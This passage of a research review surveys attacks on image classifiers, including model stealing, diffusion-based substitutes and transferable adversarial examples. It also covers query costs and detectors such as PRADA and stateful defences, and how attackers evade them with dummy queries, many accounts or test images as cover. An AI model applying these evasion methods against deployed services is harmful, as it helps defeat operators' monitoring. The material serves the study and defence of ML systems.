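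Setting aside some generated images for checking doesn't solve the problem, because a substitute's agreement with the target on them may not carry over to real images. Real images would help much more. With 100 suitable photographs, an attacker could measure agreement to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to tell a substitute that agrees with the target 51% of the time from one that agrees 74% of the time. Anyone could take such photographs for CIFAR-10, whose classes include cats and lorries. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, recommends counting the labels for such a check as part of the query budget.

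An attacker who only wants to fool the target can choose a substitute more easily by sending the target some altered inputs made with each one and seeing which work. This uses queries, but the attacker already has the inputs.

### Images made from text prompts

An attacker can use a generator that someone else has already trained. Diffusion models, which make an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps, can produce realistic photographs from a written description.

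Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, used Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model of this kind. For each dataset, they generated 200,000 images from prompts that named the target's classes, such as "a photo of a church". They shrank the images to the target's input size and trained a substitute on them, using the class name in each prompt as the label. They then sent each image in a small subset to the target once and trained the substitute further on the target's hard labels.

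The table gives results for a ResNet-34 target, a common image classifier. ImageNette, ImageSquawk, ImageYellow and ImageFruit are ten-class subsets of ImageNet, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Dataset | Queries | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.92% | 81.51% |
| ImageNette | 1,000 | 92.26% | 69.97% |
| ImageSquawk | 30 | 92.47% | 73.64% |
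| ImageYellow | 50 | 90.82% | 64.14% |
| ImageFruit | 130 | 78.52% | 62.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.89% | 60.51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200,000 | 64.55% | 45.97% |

With 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the older methods that Shi and colleagues tested did little better than guessing. The best, DisGUIDE, scored 12.57%. These methods were built for budgets of millions of queries, and their generators were still producing noise after 5,000.

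Most of the substitute's accuracy came from Stable Diffusion rather than the target. On CIFAR-10, the substitute was 80.6% accurate before the first query, and 200,000 queries raised this only to 87.86%. On CIFAR-100, it started at 45.5%, and 150,000 queries added 15 points. When Shi and colleagues skipped training on prompt labels and used only the target's outputs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.8% to 47.9%.

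For everyday objects, an image generator can therefore partly replace a labelled test set. The attacker gets realistic images and reasonable labels without querying the target or collecting photographs. But a substitute trained only on prompt labels learns what cats and lorries look like, and nothing about the target's mistakes. An attacker who can build an 80% accurate classifier this way also has less reason to steal one.

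The method also produced adversarial examples that transferred. Shi and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, about a tenth of the ε = 0.3 used in the MNIST attacks. With 150,000 hard-label queries on CIFAR-10, they compared success rates for the fast gradient sign method and for a version that takes several smaller steps:

| Source of the substitute | Any wrong answer, one step | Any wrong answer, several steps | A chosen wrong answer, several steps |
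|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 7.48% | 10.76% | 3.19% |
| DaST | 8.62% | 11.94% | 3.71% |
| DFME | 14.78% | 19.54% | 10.95% |
| Diffusion images | 63.54% | 70.79% | 70.72% |

The abstract gives a success rate of 98.68%, but that result required confidence scores.

The most accurate substitute did not always fool the target best. During training on prompt labels, accuracy kept rising, but attack success peaked within about five passes through the data and then declined. Shi and colleagues recommend stopping early if the goal is to make adversarial examples. In a separate test, giving the attacker more queries raised both accuracy and attack success.

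Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, also use Stable Diffusion, but they search its internal space for images about which the target is uncertain. With hard labels, they report these levels of agreement between substitute and target:

| Dataset | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% |

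There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, the search looks for images whose class probabilities have high entropy, meaning they are spread over several classes. A single hard label always has zero entropy, so entropy would not be able to guide the search in the hard-label setting. Second, the comparison results are surprising. Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% agreement for DFME on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 hard-label queries, while Nguyen and colleagues got a DFME substitute with only 59.09% accuracy after 30 million queries that returned full scores.

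### What "data-free" leaves out

Papers use "data-free" in two senses, according to Oliynyk and colleagues. In the strict sense, the attacker uses no real data at any stage. In the looser sense, the substitute never trains on real data, but the generator may have. They note that a pretrained generator brings in knowledge from its own training images, and they ask researchers to report this among the attacker's resources.

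Sanyal and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 show how large this hidden contribution can be. The substitute reached 43.56% accuracy when they prepared the generator with drawn shapes, and 72.83% when they used CIFAR-10 photographs. The target's accuracy was 78.52%. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have different classes, but Truong and colleagues note that both came from the same larger set of small web images. The attacker also sent some of the CIFAR-10 photographs to the target as queries at the start of the attack. An attacker with CIFAR-10 had no CIFAR-100 images but did have 50,000 photographs of similar size and style.

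Prompt-based attacks also need the class names. A service that returns labels such as "church" or "parachute" reveals these names in its answers, but one that returns only "category 17" does not. An attacker could guess what that label means from the images that receive it, but this takes queries and works only if the generator happens to produce images of that class.

The biggest drawback of having no data is often the number of queries an attacker needs. MetaDFME makes 10 million queries on CIFAR-10, or 200 for every image in the target's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues found that data-free attacks with query budgets in the millions used at least 100 queries per training image, whereas most of the other attacks used at most one. For small, low-resolution images, an attacker therefore needed at least 100 synthetic queries to make up for each real example. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude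 that such attacks don't appear to be a practical threat to complex tasks. Their estimate covers attacks that train a generator from scratch. The diffusion attack uses far fewer queries, but only because somebody else has already collected the data and trained the diffusion model.

### Harder tasks

Substitutes usually fall further behind their targets as the number of classes grows. MetaDFME's substitute reached 99% of the target's accuracy on SVHN, 89% on CIFAR-10 and 73% on CIFAR-100. MNIST is an exception, since the substitute reached 95% there, less than on SVHN, although MNIST's digits are simpler than SVHN's photographs.

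The diffusion attack declined less between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, from 87% of the target's accuracy to 76%, but it used 30 times as many queries on the harder dataset. It also did worse on the larger images of ImageNette, where the substitute reached 76% of the target's accuracy even though there are only ten classes, although the attack used a fifth as many queries as on CIFAR-10.

There is little evidence about harder tasks. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 45 attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and only eight attacked one for CIFAR-100. Nguyen and colleagues did not test MetaDFME on ImageNet.

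Switching from photographs to other kinds of data may matter even more than adding classes. *FlowGuard* (2026) studies data-free theft of intrusion detectors for energy systems, which look for signs of attack in network data. A diffusion model trained on web pictures can't produce network data. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the availability of public pretrained models varies by data type, so attackers in fields without a suitable generator may have to use queries to train their own.

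## Experiments that vary how much the attacker's data resembles the target's

An attacker without a suitable image generator may still have many real photographs, but of the wrong subjects. Several studies test how well such an attacker does by keeping the attack fixed and changing the data. They vary the number of images the attacker starts with, how closely those images resemble the target's, and whether the attacker can query the target. Some studies change two of these at once, which makes it harder to tell which change caused the result.

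### Copying a model with unrelated photographs

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes an attacker who doesn't know what data the target was trained or tested on, how the target works internally, or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the target a large set of photographs and trains a copy on the class probabilities it returns. If the target sorts birds by species, a photograph of a teapot still gets a score for every species, and the copy learns to give the same scores. Orekondy and colleagues estimated that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

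Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* and then changed its conditions. Their attacker queried each target with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 1,000 classes, and received the target's score for every class. The target and the copy both started from a pretrained ResNet-34.

| Target's task | Labels also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Gap in points |
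|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 256 classes | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 2.4 |
| Bird species, 200 classes | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 6.3 |
| German traffic signs, 43 classes | None | 98.1% | 94.8% | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | None | 94.6% | 88.2% | 6.4 |
| Eye disease in retina scans, 5 classes | None | 71.1% | 53.5% | 17.6 |

The gap is roughly the most that test images could have added, because a copy trained on the target's answers is unlikely to be much more accurate than the target. For four of the five tasks, the gap is under seven points, so an attacker with varied photographs, a pretrained network and full scores would have gained little from the test set.

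Shared labels do not explain which copies did well. Traffic signs have no labels in common with ImageNet, yet the copy of the traffic-sign model kept 97% of its target's accuracy, the same share as the copy of the everyday-object model. Labels are also a crude measure of similarity. ImageNet has many photographs of dogs, but it sorts them by breed and has no class called "dog".

Attacks using unrelated photographs also needed far fewer queries than those using generated images. The copy of the CIFAR-10 target reached 88.2% accuracy with 100,000 queries, while Truong and colleagues' data-free attack needed 20 million to reach 88.1% against a similar target. The data-free attacker had no pretrained network, so the photographs don't account for the whole difference.

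### When unrelated photographs stop working

Atli and colleagues also attacked the other four targets using retina scans as queries. The copies' accuracy fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%, from at least 70.9% with ImageNet queries. The retina collection has about 85,000 training images, so a shortage of images is an unlikely cause. Retina scans all look much alike, so the drop probably came more from losing ImageNet's variety than from losing any particular subject.

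The results for individual classes also suggest that coverage matters. The CIFAR-10 copy was weakest on horses (79% correct, compared with the target's 96%) and deer (84%, compared with 95%). The target had assigned relatively few of the attacker's photographs to either class.

The strong results also depended on pretraining. When the traffic-sign target was a five-layer network trained from scratch, the copy reached 54.5% accuracy, compared with the target's 91.5%. For a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 61.4% and 84.5%. A copy built on another pretrained network, VGG-16, still reached 90.1% against the ResNet-34 traffic-sign target, so a difference in architecture cannot explain most of these gaps. Two pretrained networks may share features learned from similar photographs. If so, part of the attacker's advantage comes from a hidden overlap in data, like the one Suya and colleagues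 found in attacks that rely on pretrained models.

Atli and colleagues also compared full scores with hard labels. The copies in these runs had different starting accuracies from those in the first table, so the two columns below can be compared only with each other.

| Target's task | Copy from full scores | Copy from hard labels | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 68.5% | 41.9% | 26.6 |
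| Bird species | 54.8% | 18.0% | 36.8 |
| Traffic signs | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 53.6% | 17.5 |
| Retina scans | 59.3% | 54.7% | 4.6 |

Atli and colleagues attribute the losses to the number of classes and describe them as low or zero for the last three targets. This account does not fit CIFAR-10, which has ten classes but lost 17.5 points, while traffic signs, with 43 classes, lost less than one. Still, hard labels can clearly make unrelated images much less useful, since the label "sparrow" for a teapot reveals far less than 200 class scores would.

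Atli and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker would know the target's task and collect images to suit it, which would improve the copy. They did not measure the improvement. For the bird classifier with hard labels, the copy had room to improve by up to 59 points.

A reader can't infer what data an attacker had from the name of the attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs Knockoff Nets, an attack designed to use unrelated photographs, but gives the attacker 20% of the target's own dataset. That share is the same size as the test set and a third the size of the target's training set.

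### How many images the attacker holds

*Beware the Black-Box* varies how many of the target's training images the attacker has, from 1% to 100%. The attacker has the target relabel these images and expands the set by Jacobian-based augmentation. The attacker then alters images using a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method with momentum. The table gives the share of altered images that an undefended target misclassified. In the last row, the attacker has all the training images with their original labels but makes no queries.

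| Attacker's share of the training set | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 or 600 images) | 20.7% | 52.5% |
| 25% (12,500 or 15,000) | 40.3% | 86.5% |
| 50% (25,000 or 30,000) | 57.4% | 89.3% |
| 75% (37,500 or 45,000) | 60.8% | 88.6% |
| 100% (50,000 or 60,000) | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| 100%, no queries | 61.6% | 64.9% |

Cutting the attacker's images from the full set to 1% lowered the attack's success rate by 53.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 36.4 on Fashion-MNIST. The rate with the full set was 3.6 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 times as high on Fashion-MNIST. Attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong label depended even more on the amount of data, and their success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 22.3% to 2.4%.

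An attacker with the benchmark's 10,000 test images would be closest to the 25% row. The attacker in that row succeeded about twice as often on CIFAR-10, and 1.6 times as often on Fashion-MNIST, as an attacker with a few hundred images. The match to an attacker with the test set is only approximate, because the attacker in the experiment held images the target had trained on.

The experiment also changes the number of queries along with the number of images. According to the published algorithm, the attacker trains on eight inputs for every starting image, so the attacker with 500 CIFAR-10 images makes about 4,000 queries and the one with all 50,000 makes about 400,000. Some of the disadvantage of the attacker with 500 images may therefore come from making fewer queries. The experiment has no condition with few images and many queries, which would separate the two effects.

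The attacker's data also affected which defences looked useful. One defence, error-correcting output codes, replaces the usual score for each class with a code word. On CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success by 14 points when the attacker had 1% of the training images, but increased it by 18.3 points when the attacker had 25%. A developer who tested only against the attacker with 25% would reject a defence that helped against the attacker with 1%.

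### What queries add to the same images

The attackers in the last two rows of the table have the same images, but only one can query the target. Queries raised success by 12.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 24 points on Fashion-MNIST. This gain combines the benefit of labels that match the target's answers with the benefit of being able to label seven synthetic inputs for every real one.

Whether data or queries mattered more depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attacker with all the images and no queries did slightly better than the one with three-quarters of the images and about 300,000 queries. On Fashion-MNIST, the attacker with a quarter of the images and access to queries beat the one with all the images and no queries by more than 21 points.

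Images can also take the place of most of the queries. In the attack designed by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SemiAdv*, the attacker has a collection of unlabelled images and sends a random subset to the target, once each, for a hard label. The substitute guesses the labels of the rest. It scores several cropped or resized versions of each image, averages the scores and then exaggerates the differences between them:

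pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pₖ is the average score for class k, and setting T below 1 makes the guess more confident. With T = 0.5, scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The substitute trains on both the target's labels and its own guesses, and on blends of pairs of images.

Fan and colleagues report success rates above 90% with a few hundred queries on average, up to 12 times fewer than competing attacks. Their attacker has a limited supply of images from the target's own distribution, and a substitute model's predictions would be of little use for images unlike any of the target's classes. An unlabeled test set would provide the images this attack needs. Giving an attacker the test set can therefore make the attack seem to require few queries, even if an attacker without it could eventually succeed too.

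### Images of the same things from another source

An attacker who knows the target's task will usually collect images of the right classes from a different source. Alecci, Conti and colleagues became interested in this case when they tried to attack commercial services and did not know what data to train a substitute on. In their paper, *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), substitutes and targets could differ in the three ways that DUMB stands for: dataset sources, model architecture and balance, meaning the proportion of training images in each class.

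The study used three two-class tasks: bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, checked them by hand and kept 10,000 per set. They trained three architectures on each set at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, which made 24 models per task. Each model then served as a substitute against all 24. The researchers ran 12,960 tests in total, using seven methods for computing adversarial examples and six simple edits, such as blurring or adding a black square.

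Architecture mattered most, as attacks did much better when the substitute and target had the same architecture and almost failed when they didn't. On the men-or-women task, the strongest method succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight combinations of matching and differing conditions. These are probably the four with matching architectures, including two where the attacker's and target's images came from different sources. If so, an attacker with the right architecture did almost as well with images from the other search engine.

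Alecci and colleagues conclude that the image source has a noticeable effect, but their evidence is weak. They plot success rates instead of listing them, so the drop in success can't be stated precisely. When source, architecture and balance all match, the substitute is the target itself, so the attacker effectively has the target's weights. Comparing that case with one where only the source differs can't isolate the effect of the source, because the attacker also loses the weights. A fairer comparison would vary the source among pairs of models that already differ in architecture or balance.

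Their statistical test doesn't make that comparison either. It compares Bing substitutes attacking Google targets with Google substitutes attacking Bing targets, so the attacker's data comes from a different source than the target's in both cases. The account of the result is also inconsistent, because the reported significant difference (p = 0.01) is for cats and dogs, where the two distributions nearly coincide, while the distributions for men and women differ. The Google targets for men and women were easier to fool, but this may be because they were less accurate.

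The two sources also probably differed little, because Bing and Google search much of the same web. The researchers removed duplicates within each set but describe no check for photographs that appear in both. An attacker whose images come from another camera or hospital could lose more.

The balance of classes had a clearer effect. On the men-or-women task, when the target had trained on a 20/80 split, images of the rarer class were easy to pass off as the common one, whatever balance the attacker's substitute had trained on. Passing off images of the common class as the rarer one was extremely hard. Malware and hate speech are usually the rare class, so this imbalance favours attackers trying to pass them off as harmless.

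*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same scheme to detectors of manipulated images. It keeps the classes balanced and varies only the dataset and the architecture, separately and together, on the grounds that attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution.

### Few images and no queries

In the "no-box" setting, the attacker has neither a large dataset nor a way to query the target. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, gave the attacker only tens of images from the target's field. Ordinary training works poorly with so few images, so they trained auto-encoders, which learn to rebuild an image from a compressed version of it, and used these to compute the adversarial changes.

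Under the attack, the average accuracy of Clarifai's celebrity-recognition service fell to 15.40%, about as low as with adversarial examples made on ArcFace, a pretrained face-recognition model. An attacker with a handful of images therefore did about as well as one with a pretrained model. As in the MetaMind experiment, the service would have made some of these errors without an attack.

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes the training as well. Its attack transforms the image directly, without a substitute model or a dataset. The attack fooled ten well-known ImageNet models 98.13% of the time on average, and the paper describes it as competitive with mainstream attacks that use a substitute.

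This seems to contradict the DUMB study, in which simple edits were generally ineffective. They did better than computed adversarial examples in only 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons per task, mostly when the architectures differed. However, the edits differed from Zhang and colleagues' transformation, and the tasks differed in what counted as success. An attacker in a two-class task has to turn a cat into a dog, whereas turning one breed of dog into another is enough with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. High success rates on ImageNet may therefore be a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a two-class malware detector.

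### Searching from a single image

An attacker who can query the target and wants to change its prediction for one image needs only that image. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker fixes a set of perpendicular directions in the space of possible images, picks one at random and moves the image a small step along it. If the target's confidence in the correct label falls, the attacker keeps the step; if not, they try the opposite one. Because the directions are perpendicular, k steps of length ε move the image at most ε√k, so a hundred steps of length 0.2 move it no more than 2. The paper shows that the search also works on Google's commercial image-recognition service.

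Data still helps this attacker, mainly by saving queries. *Spanning attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) restricts the search to changes that are combinations of unlabelled images the attacker already has. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, but combinations of 1,000 images cover at most 1,000 dimensions, so there are far fewer directions to try. The restriction made a wide variety of existing attacks more efficient, whether the target model returned confidence scores or only hard labels. The pretrained models in Suya and colleagues' comparison also saved queries, without changing the final success rate.

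A test set may therefore add little to what an attacker can eventually achieve when trying to change a single prediction, but only if the attacker can make enough queries and the target answers consistently. *Beware the Black-Box* leaves query-only attacks out of its experiments because earlier work suggested that randomising the target, or even adding a little noise to each input, might be enough to stop them.

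A single-image search does not help someone copy a model, because it reveals the target's behaviour only around one input. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that substitutes built for making adversarial examples classify much less accurately than those built as copies. Similarly, in the MetaMind attack, replacing the test images with drawn digits reduced the substitute's accuracy more than its ability to fool the target. Test data can therefore help much more with copying a model than with fooling it, although the ImageNet results show that varied photographs can replace most of it when the target returns full scores and both models are pretrained.

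### Whether task difficulty explains the differences

Alecci and colleagues found that attacks transferred best on the hardest of their three tasks, telling men from women. Their models scored between 0.82 and 0.95 on this task, where 1 is perfect, and attacks on them worked well. On bikes and motorbikes, the models scored 0.96 to 0.99 and attacks transferred poorly. *Beware the Black-Box* shows the opposite pattern. Every attacker in the table did worse on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST, which is usually easier.

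The two findings are compatible if "difficulty" means something different in each. A target that often makes mistakes has many inputs close to its decision boundary, so a small change is more likely to fool it. That could explain the DUMB result but not the other one, because the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST targets were almost equally accurate, at 92.78% and 93.56%. Those two tasks may differ instead in how many examples a substitute needs. Six hundred small grey pictures of clothing may be enough to learn roughly what separates a shirt from a boot, while 500 colour photographs may be too few to learn to separate animals and vehicles. A task can have one kind of difficulty without the other, and only the need for more examples makes the attacker's data more valuable.

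Architecture could instead explain some of the difference between the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 results, given how much it mattered in the DUMB study. *Beware the Black-Box* uses one substitute design throughout, a plain stack of convolutional layers, which resembles the VGG-16 target for Fashion-MNIST more than the ResNet-56 target for CIFAR-10.

None of these studies independently varies the number of images, their source and query access against the same target. Testing every combination of two levels of each would take eight substitутes per target, far fewer than the 72 models that Alecci and colleagues trained.

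## Query budgets and the detection of contrived inputs

An attacker without the test set usually has to send more queries, and many of them look unlike anything an ordinary user would send. These queries cost money, and the service's operator may detect them. If cost or detection stops the attack, an attacker who builds a synthetic dataset is no more realistic than one who holds the test set.

### What queries cost

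Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, charges $0.001 per image to label the first million images in a month and $0.0008 per image for the next four million (*Amazon Rekognition pricing*), so two million queries in one month cost $1,800. Google's Cloud Vision processes the first 1,000 images each month for free and charges $1.50 per thousand after that, up to five million (*Cloud Vision pricing*).

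| Queries | An attack of this size | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Augmentation from 100 seeds, against Amazon's digit classifier | $0.80 | Free |
| 200,000 | Diffusion images, against a Tiny-ImageNet classifier | $200 | $298.50 |
| 2,000,000 | Data-free extraction, against an SVHN classifier | $1,800 | $2,998.50 |

AWS also offers new customers up to $200 in credit, which could pay for all 200,000 queries. An attacker who already held MNIST's 10,000 test images could have them labelled for $10. Only exact extraction from hard labels is prohibitively expensive. Its 5.3 billion queries would cost about $1.3 million even at $0.00025 per image, the lowest labelling rate in AWS's examples.

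These prices apply to companies that sell predictions. A spam filter or a bank's cheque reader doesn't charge for queries, so the attacker's budget depends on how many inputs the operator accepts before reacting.

### PRADA: testing the distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a detector that looks at how one user's queries relate to each other and ignores what they show. For each new query, PRADA finds the closest earlier query that the target put in the same class and records the distance between the two. To save memory, it compares the new query with only a subset of the earlier ones. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

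W = (Σᵢ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the aᵢ are constants based on the values expected in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed, as Juuti and colleagues expect from ordinary use. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold, δ.

Jacobian-based augmentation is easy to detect this way because each step moves every pixel by the same amount. With a step of 0.1, a new MNIST image lies about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the image it came from, or slightly less if some pixels are already fully black or white. The distances therefore cluster at a few values.

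To measure false alarms, Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 ordinary users, who each sent 6,000 images of digits, road signs or random pixels. They divided each user's queries into blocks of 50 and counted each block with an alert as one false alarm. The last three columns of the table show how many queries each attack made before PRADA detected it.

| Target | δ | False alarms | Jacobian-based augmentation | Variant with larger steps | Line search by Tramèr and colleagues |
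|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.95 | 0% | 120 | 140 | 5,560 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0% | 120 | 130 | 5,560 |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0% | 430 | Missed | 5,020 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | Missed | 5,020 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1% | 430 | 440 | 5,020 |

PRADA detected all the earlier attacks without false alarms at suitable thresholds. The alarm usually came soon after the attacker switched from real or random images to synthetic ones. On MNIST, it came after 100 real seed images and only 20 to 40 synthetic ones. An attacker who planned 800 queries from one account would lose about 85% of them if the service blocked the account at the first alarm.

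The 0.1% in the last row excludes ordinary use such as a car photographing a road sign repeatedly as it approaches. These similar images caused many false alarms at that threshold, so a service with such users would have to lower the threshold and would then miss the large-step attack.

An attacker can also hide useful queries among dummy ones that make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten dummy queries for every useful one, and several simple methods of generating the dummies failed. By their estimate, an augmentation attack on MNIST would need 15,874 queries instead of 1,600, which would still cost only about $16 at AWS's rate.

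### Test images as cover

Some of the simulated ordinary users in the PRADA experiments sent MNIST images to an MNIST classifier. An attacker who sends the test set for labelling does the same thing, so PRADA has nothing to detect. Besides providing information, test data therefore helps an attacker avoid detection, an advantage that comparisons of substitute accuracy don't measure.

Attackers may also avoid detection by querying with real photographs of other subjects. *D-ADD* reports that PRADA works well against Jacobian-based augmentation but is insensitive to Knockoff Nets, even when the attacker queries an MNIST classifier with pictures of clothing. *D-ADD* also describes PRADA as insensitive to data-free extraction, but *FlowGuard* reports that PRADA detected 84% of the queries from MAZE and 83% of those from DisGUIDE, both data-free attacks, when they came from one account. That result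 comes from one run of 200 queries per attack, so it is weak evidence about attacks that send millions.

### Stateful detection

Stateful detection checks for near-duplicate queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design. The service stores a compact fingerprint of each query and compares every new query with the stored ones. If the new query is too similar to an earlier one, the service rejects it or bans the account.

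Comparing each new query with stored earlier ones works against attacks that search around a single image, such as the Boundary and Square attacks, because they send many slightly different versions of that image. Some systems keep a separate store for each account. Others, such as Blacklight, compare queries from all accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker. Blacklight's developers proposed emptying its store once a day and estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack.

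Feng and colleagues nevertheless showed that adaptive attackers have defeated several of these defences. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found weaknesses in three newer systems whose developers had reported that no attack succeeded. Adding random cropping and resizing of each input reduced attack success by up to 26.5%. They also noted that one system would need about 95 GB to store 100 queries from each of a million users, and that its developers had not reported a false-alarm rate.

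PRADA and near-duplicate detection are sensitive to different attacks. In this table, "probably" marks an inference from how the attack works.

| What the attacker sends | PRADA | Near-duplicate detection |
|---|---|---|
| Many versions of one image | Proposed but untested | Yes, unless the attacker adapts |
| Jacobian-based augmentation | Yes | Probably, as each seed has many close versions |
| Images from a generator trained during the attack | Studies disagree | Probably only if the attacker estimates slopes with small steps |
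| Unrelated real photographs | No, according to *D-ADD* | Probably not |
| Test images | No | Probably not |
| Only the finished adversarial example | No | No |

The last row describes an attacker who trains a substitute offline, for example on a labelled test set. Ali and colleagues note that stateful defences were not designed for such attacks.

### Queries that trigger a filter

Counting queries treats them all as equally costly, which is wrong for a system that looks for forbidden content. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a holiday photograph costs the attacker almost nothing to upload, while an image that the filter flags can get the account suspended. They propose this measure instead:

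cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and each has a basic cost of c₀. Q_flagged is the number of queries the filter flags, and each of those has an extra cost of c_flagged. In the six attacks measured on ImageNet, the target flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries.

Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned several attacks to approach the decision boundary from the harmless side, which takes more queries but triggers the filter less often. They tried one of these, a variant of the RayS attack, on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the variant took 311, with 79 flagged. Under a policy like Meta's, which restricts an account after seven violations, the original would use up 25 accounts and the variant 12.

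For other attacks, the ranking depends on how much more weight a flagged query gets than an ordinary one. The totals below use the medians that Debenedetti and colleagues report for ImageNet and count each ordinary query as 1.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost if c_flagged = 1,000 | Cost if c_flagged = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 5.0 million | 49.8 million |
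| OPT, redesigned | About 1.67 million | 686 | 2.4 million | 8.5 million |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 1.0 million | 9.5 million |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned | About 1.13 million | 611 | 1.7 million | 7.2 million |

HopSkipJump is the most efficient attack at a ratio of 1,000, but both redesigned attacks are more efficient at 10,000. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio lies between the two, so it is unclear which attack is most efficient in practice.

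Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that harmless queries also use up accounts. They calculate that 100 flagged posts on X would use up about 10 accounts, while the million harmless posts that go with them would use up about 400. The second figure assumes that the attacker abandons each account on reaching its daily limit of 2,400 posts. An attacker who kept reusing accounts could send the million posts from 10 of them in about six weeks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) doubts that even the redesigned attacks are realistic, because a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender.

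Debenedetti and colleagues note that an attacker who trains a substitute faces the same problem, because the substitute needs examples that the target flags, but they did not measure how many. If half of an 800-query dataset were flagged, an attacker limited to seven violations per account would need 58 accounts. A 200,000-query dataset would require more than 14,000. An attacker with a labelled test set can train the substitute without these accounts. So can one who queries a detector sold as a separate service, since its operator expects customers to send forbidden images.

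### Spreading queries over many accounts

Juuti and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough accounts can evade PRADA. The test starts only after about 100 queries, so an attacker could stay below that number by using roughly 8 accounts for 800 queries, 2,000 accounts for 200,000 and 20,000 accounts for 2 million. When *FlowGuard* spread 200 queries over 100 accounts, PRADA's detection rate fell to zero because each account made only two queries, too few to start the test.

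The effort of opening accounts therefore limits large attacks more than the price of queries does. *ADAGE* (2025), a defence for models that process graphs, suggests further discouraging the use of many accounts by charging for them and transforming each account's outputs differently, so that the attacker would have to reconcile them. Transforming the outputs is of little use when the target returns only a class name.

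A defender can also judge each query by its content, regardless of which account sent it. *FlowGuard* does this with a model of what legitimate inputs look like. It caught 96.5% of MAZE's queries and all of DisGUIDE's, but it also blocked 17% of legitimate images. If one query in a thousand were part of an attack, only about one blocked query in 177 would be malicious. The legitimate images came from CIFAR-10, so a CIFAR-10 test image sent by an attacker would usually pass.

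Other recent work looks for patterns across accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares whole batches of traffic, from one account or many, with a sample of ordinary use. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to records of real chatbot conversations. Monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught almost nothing. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual topics caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms.

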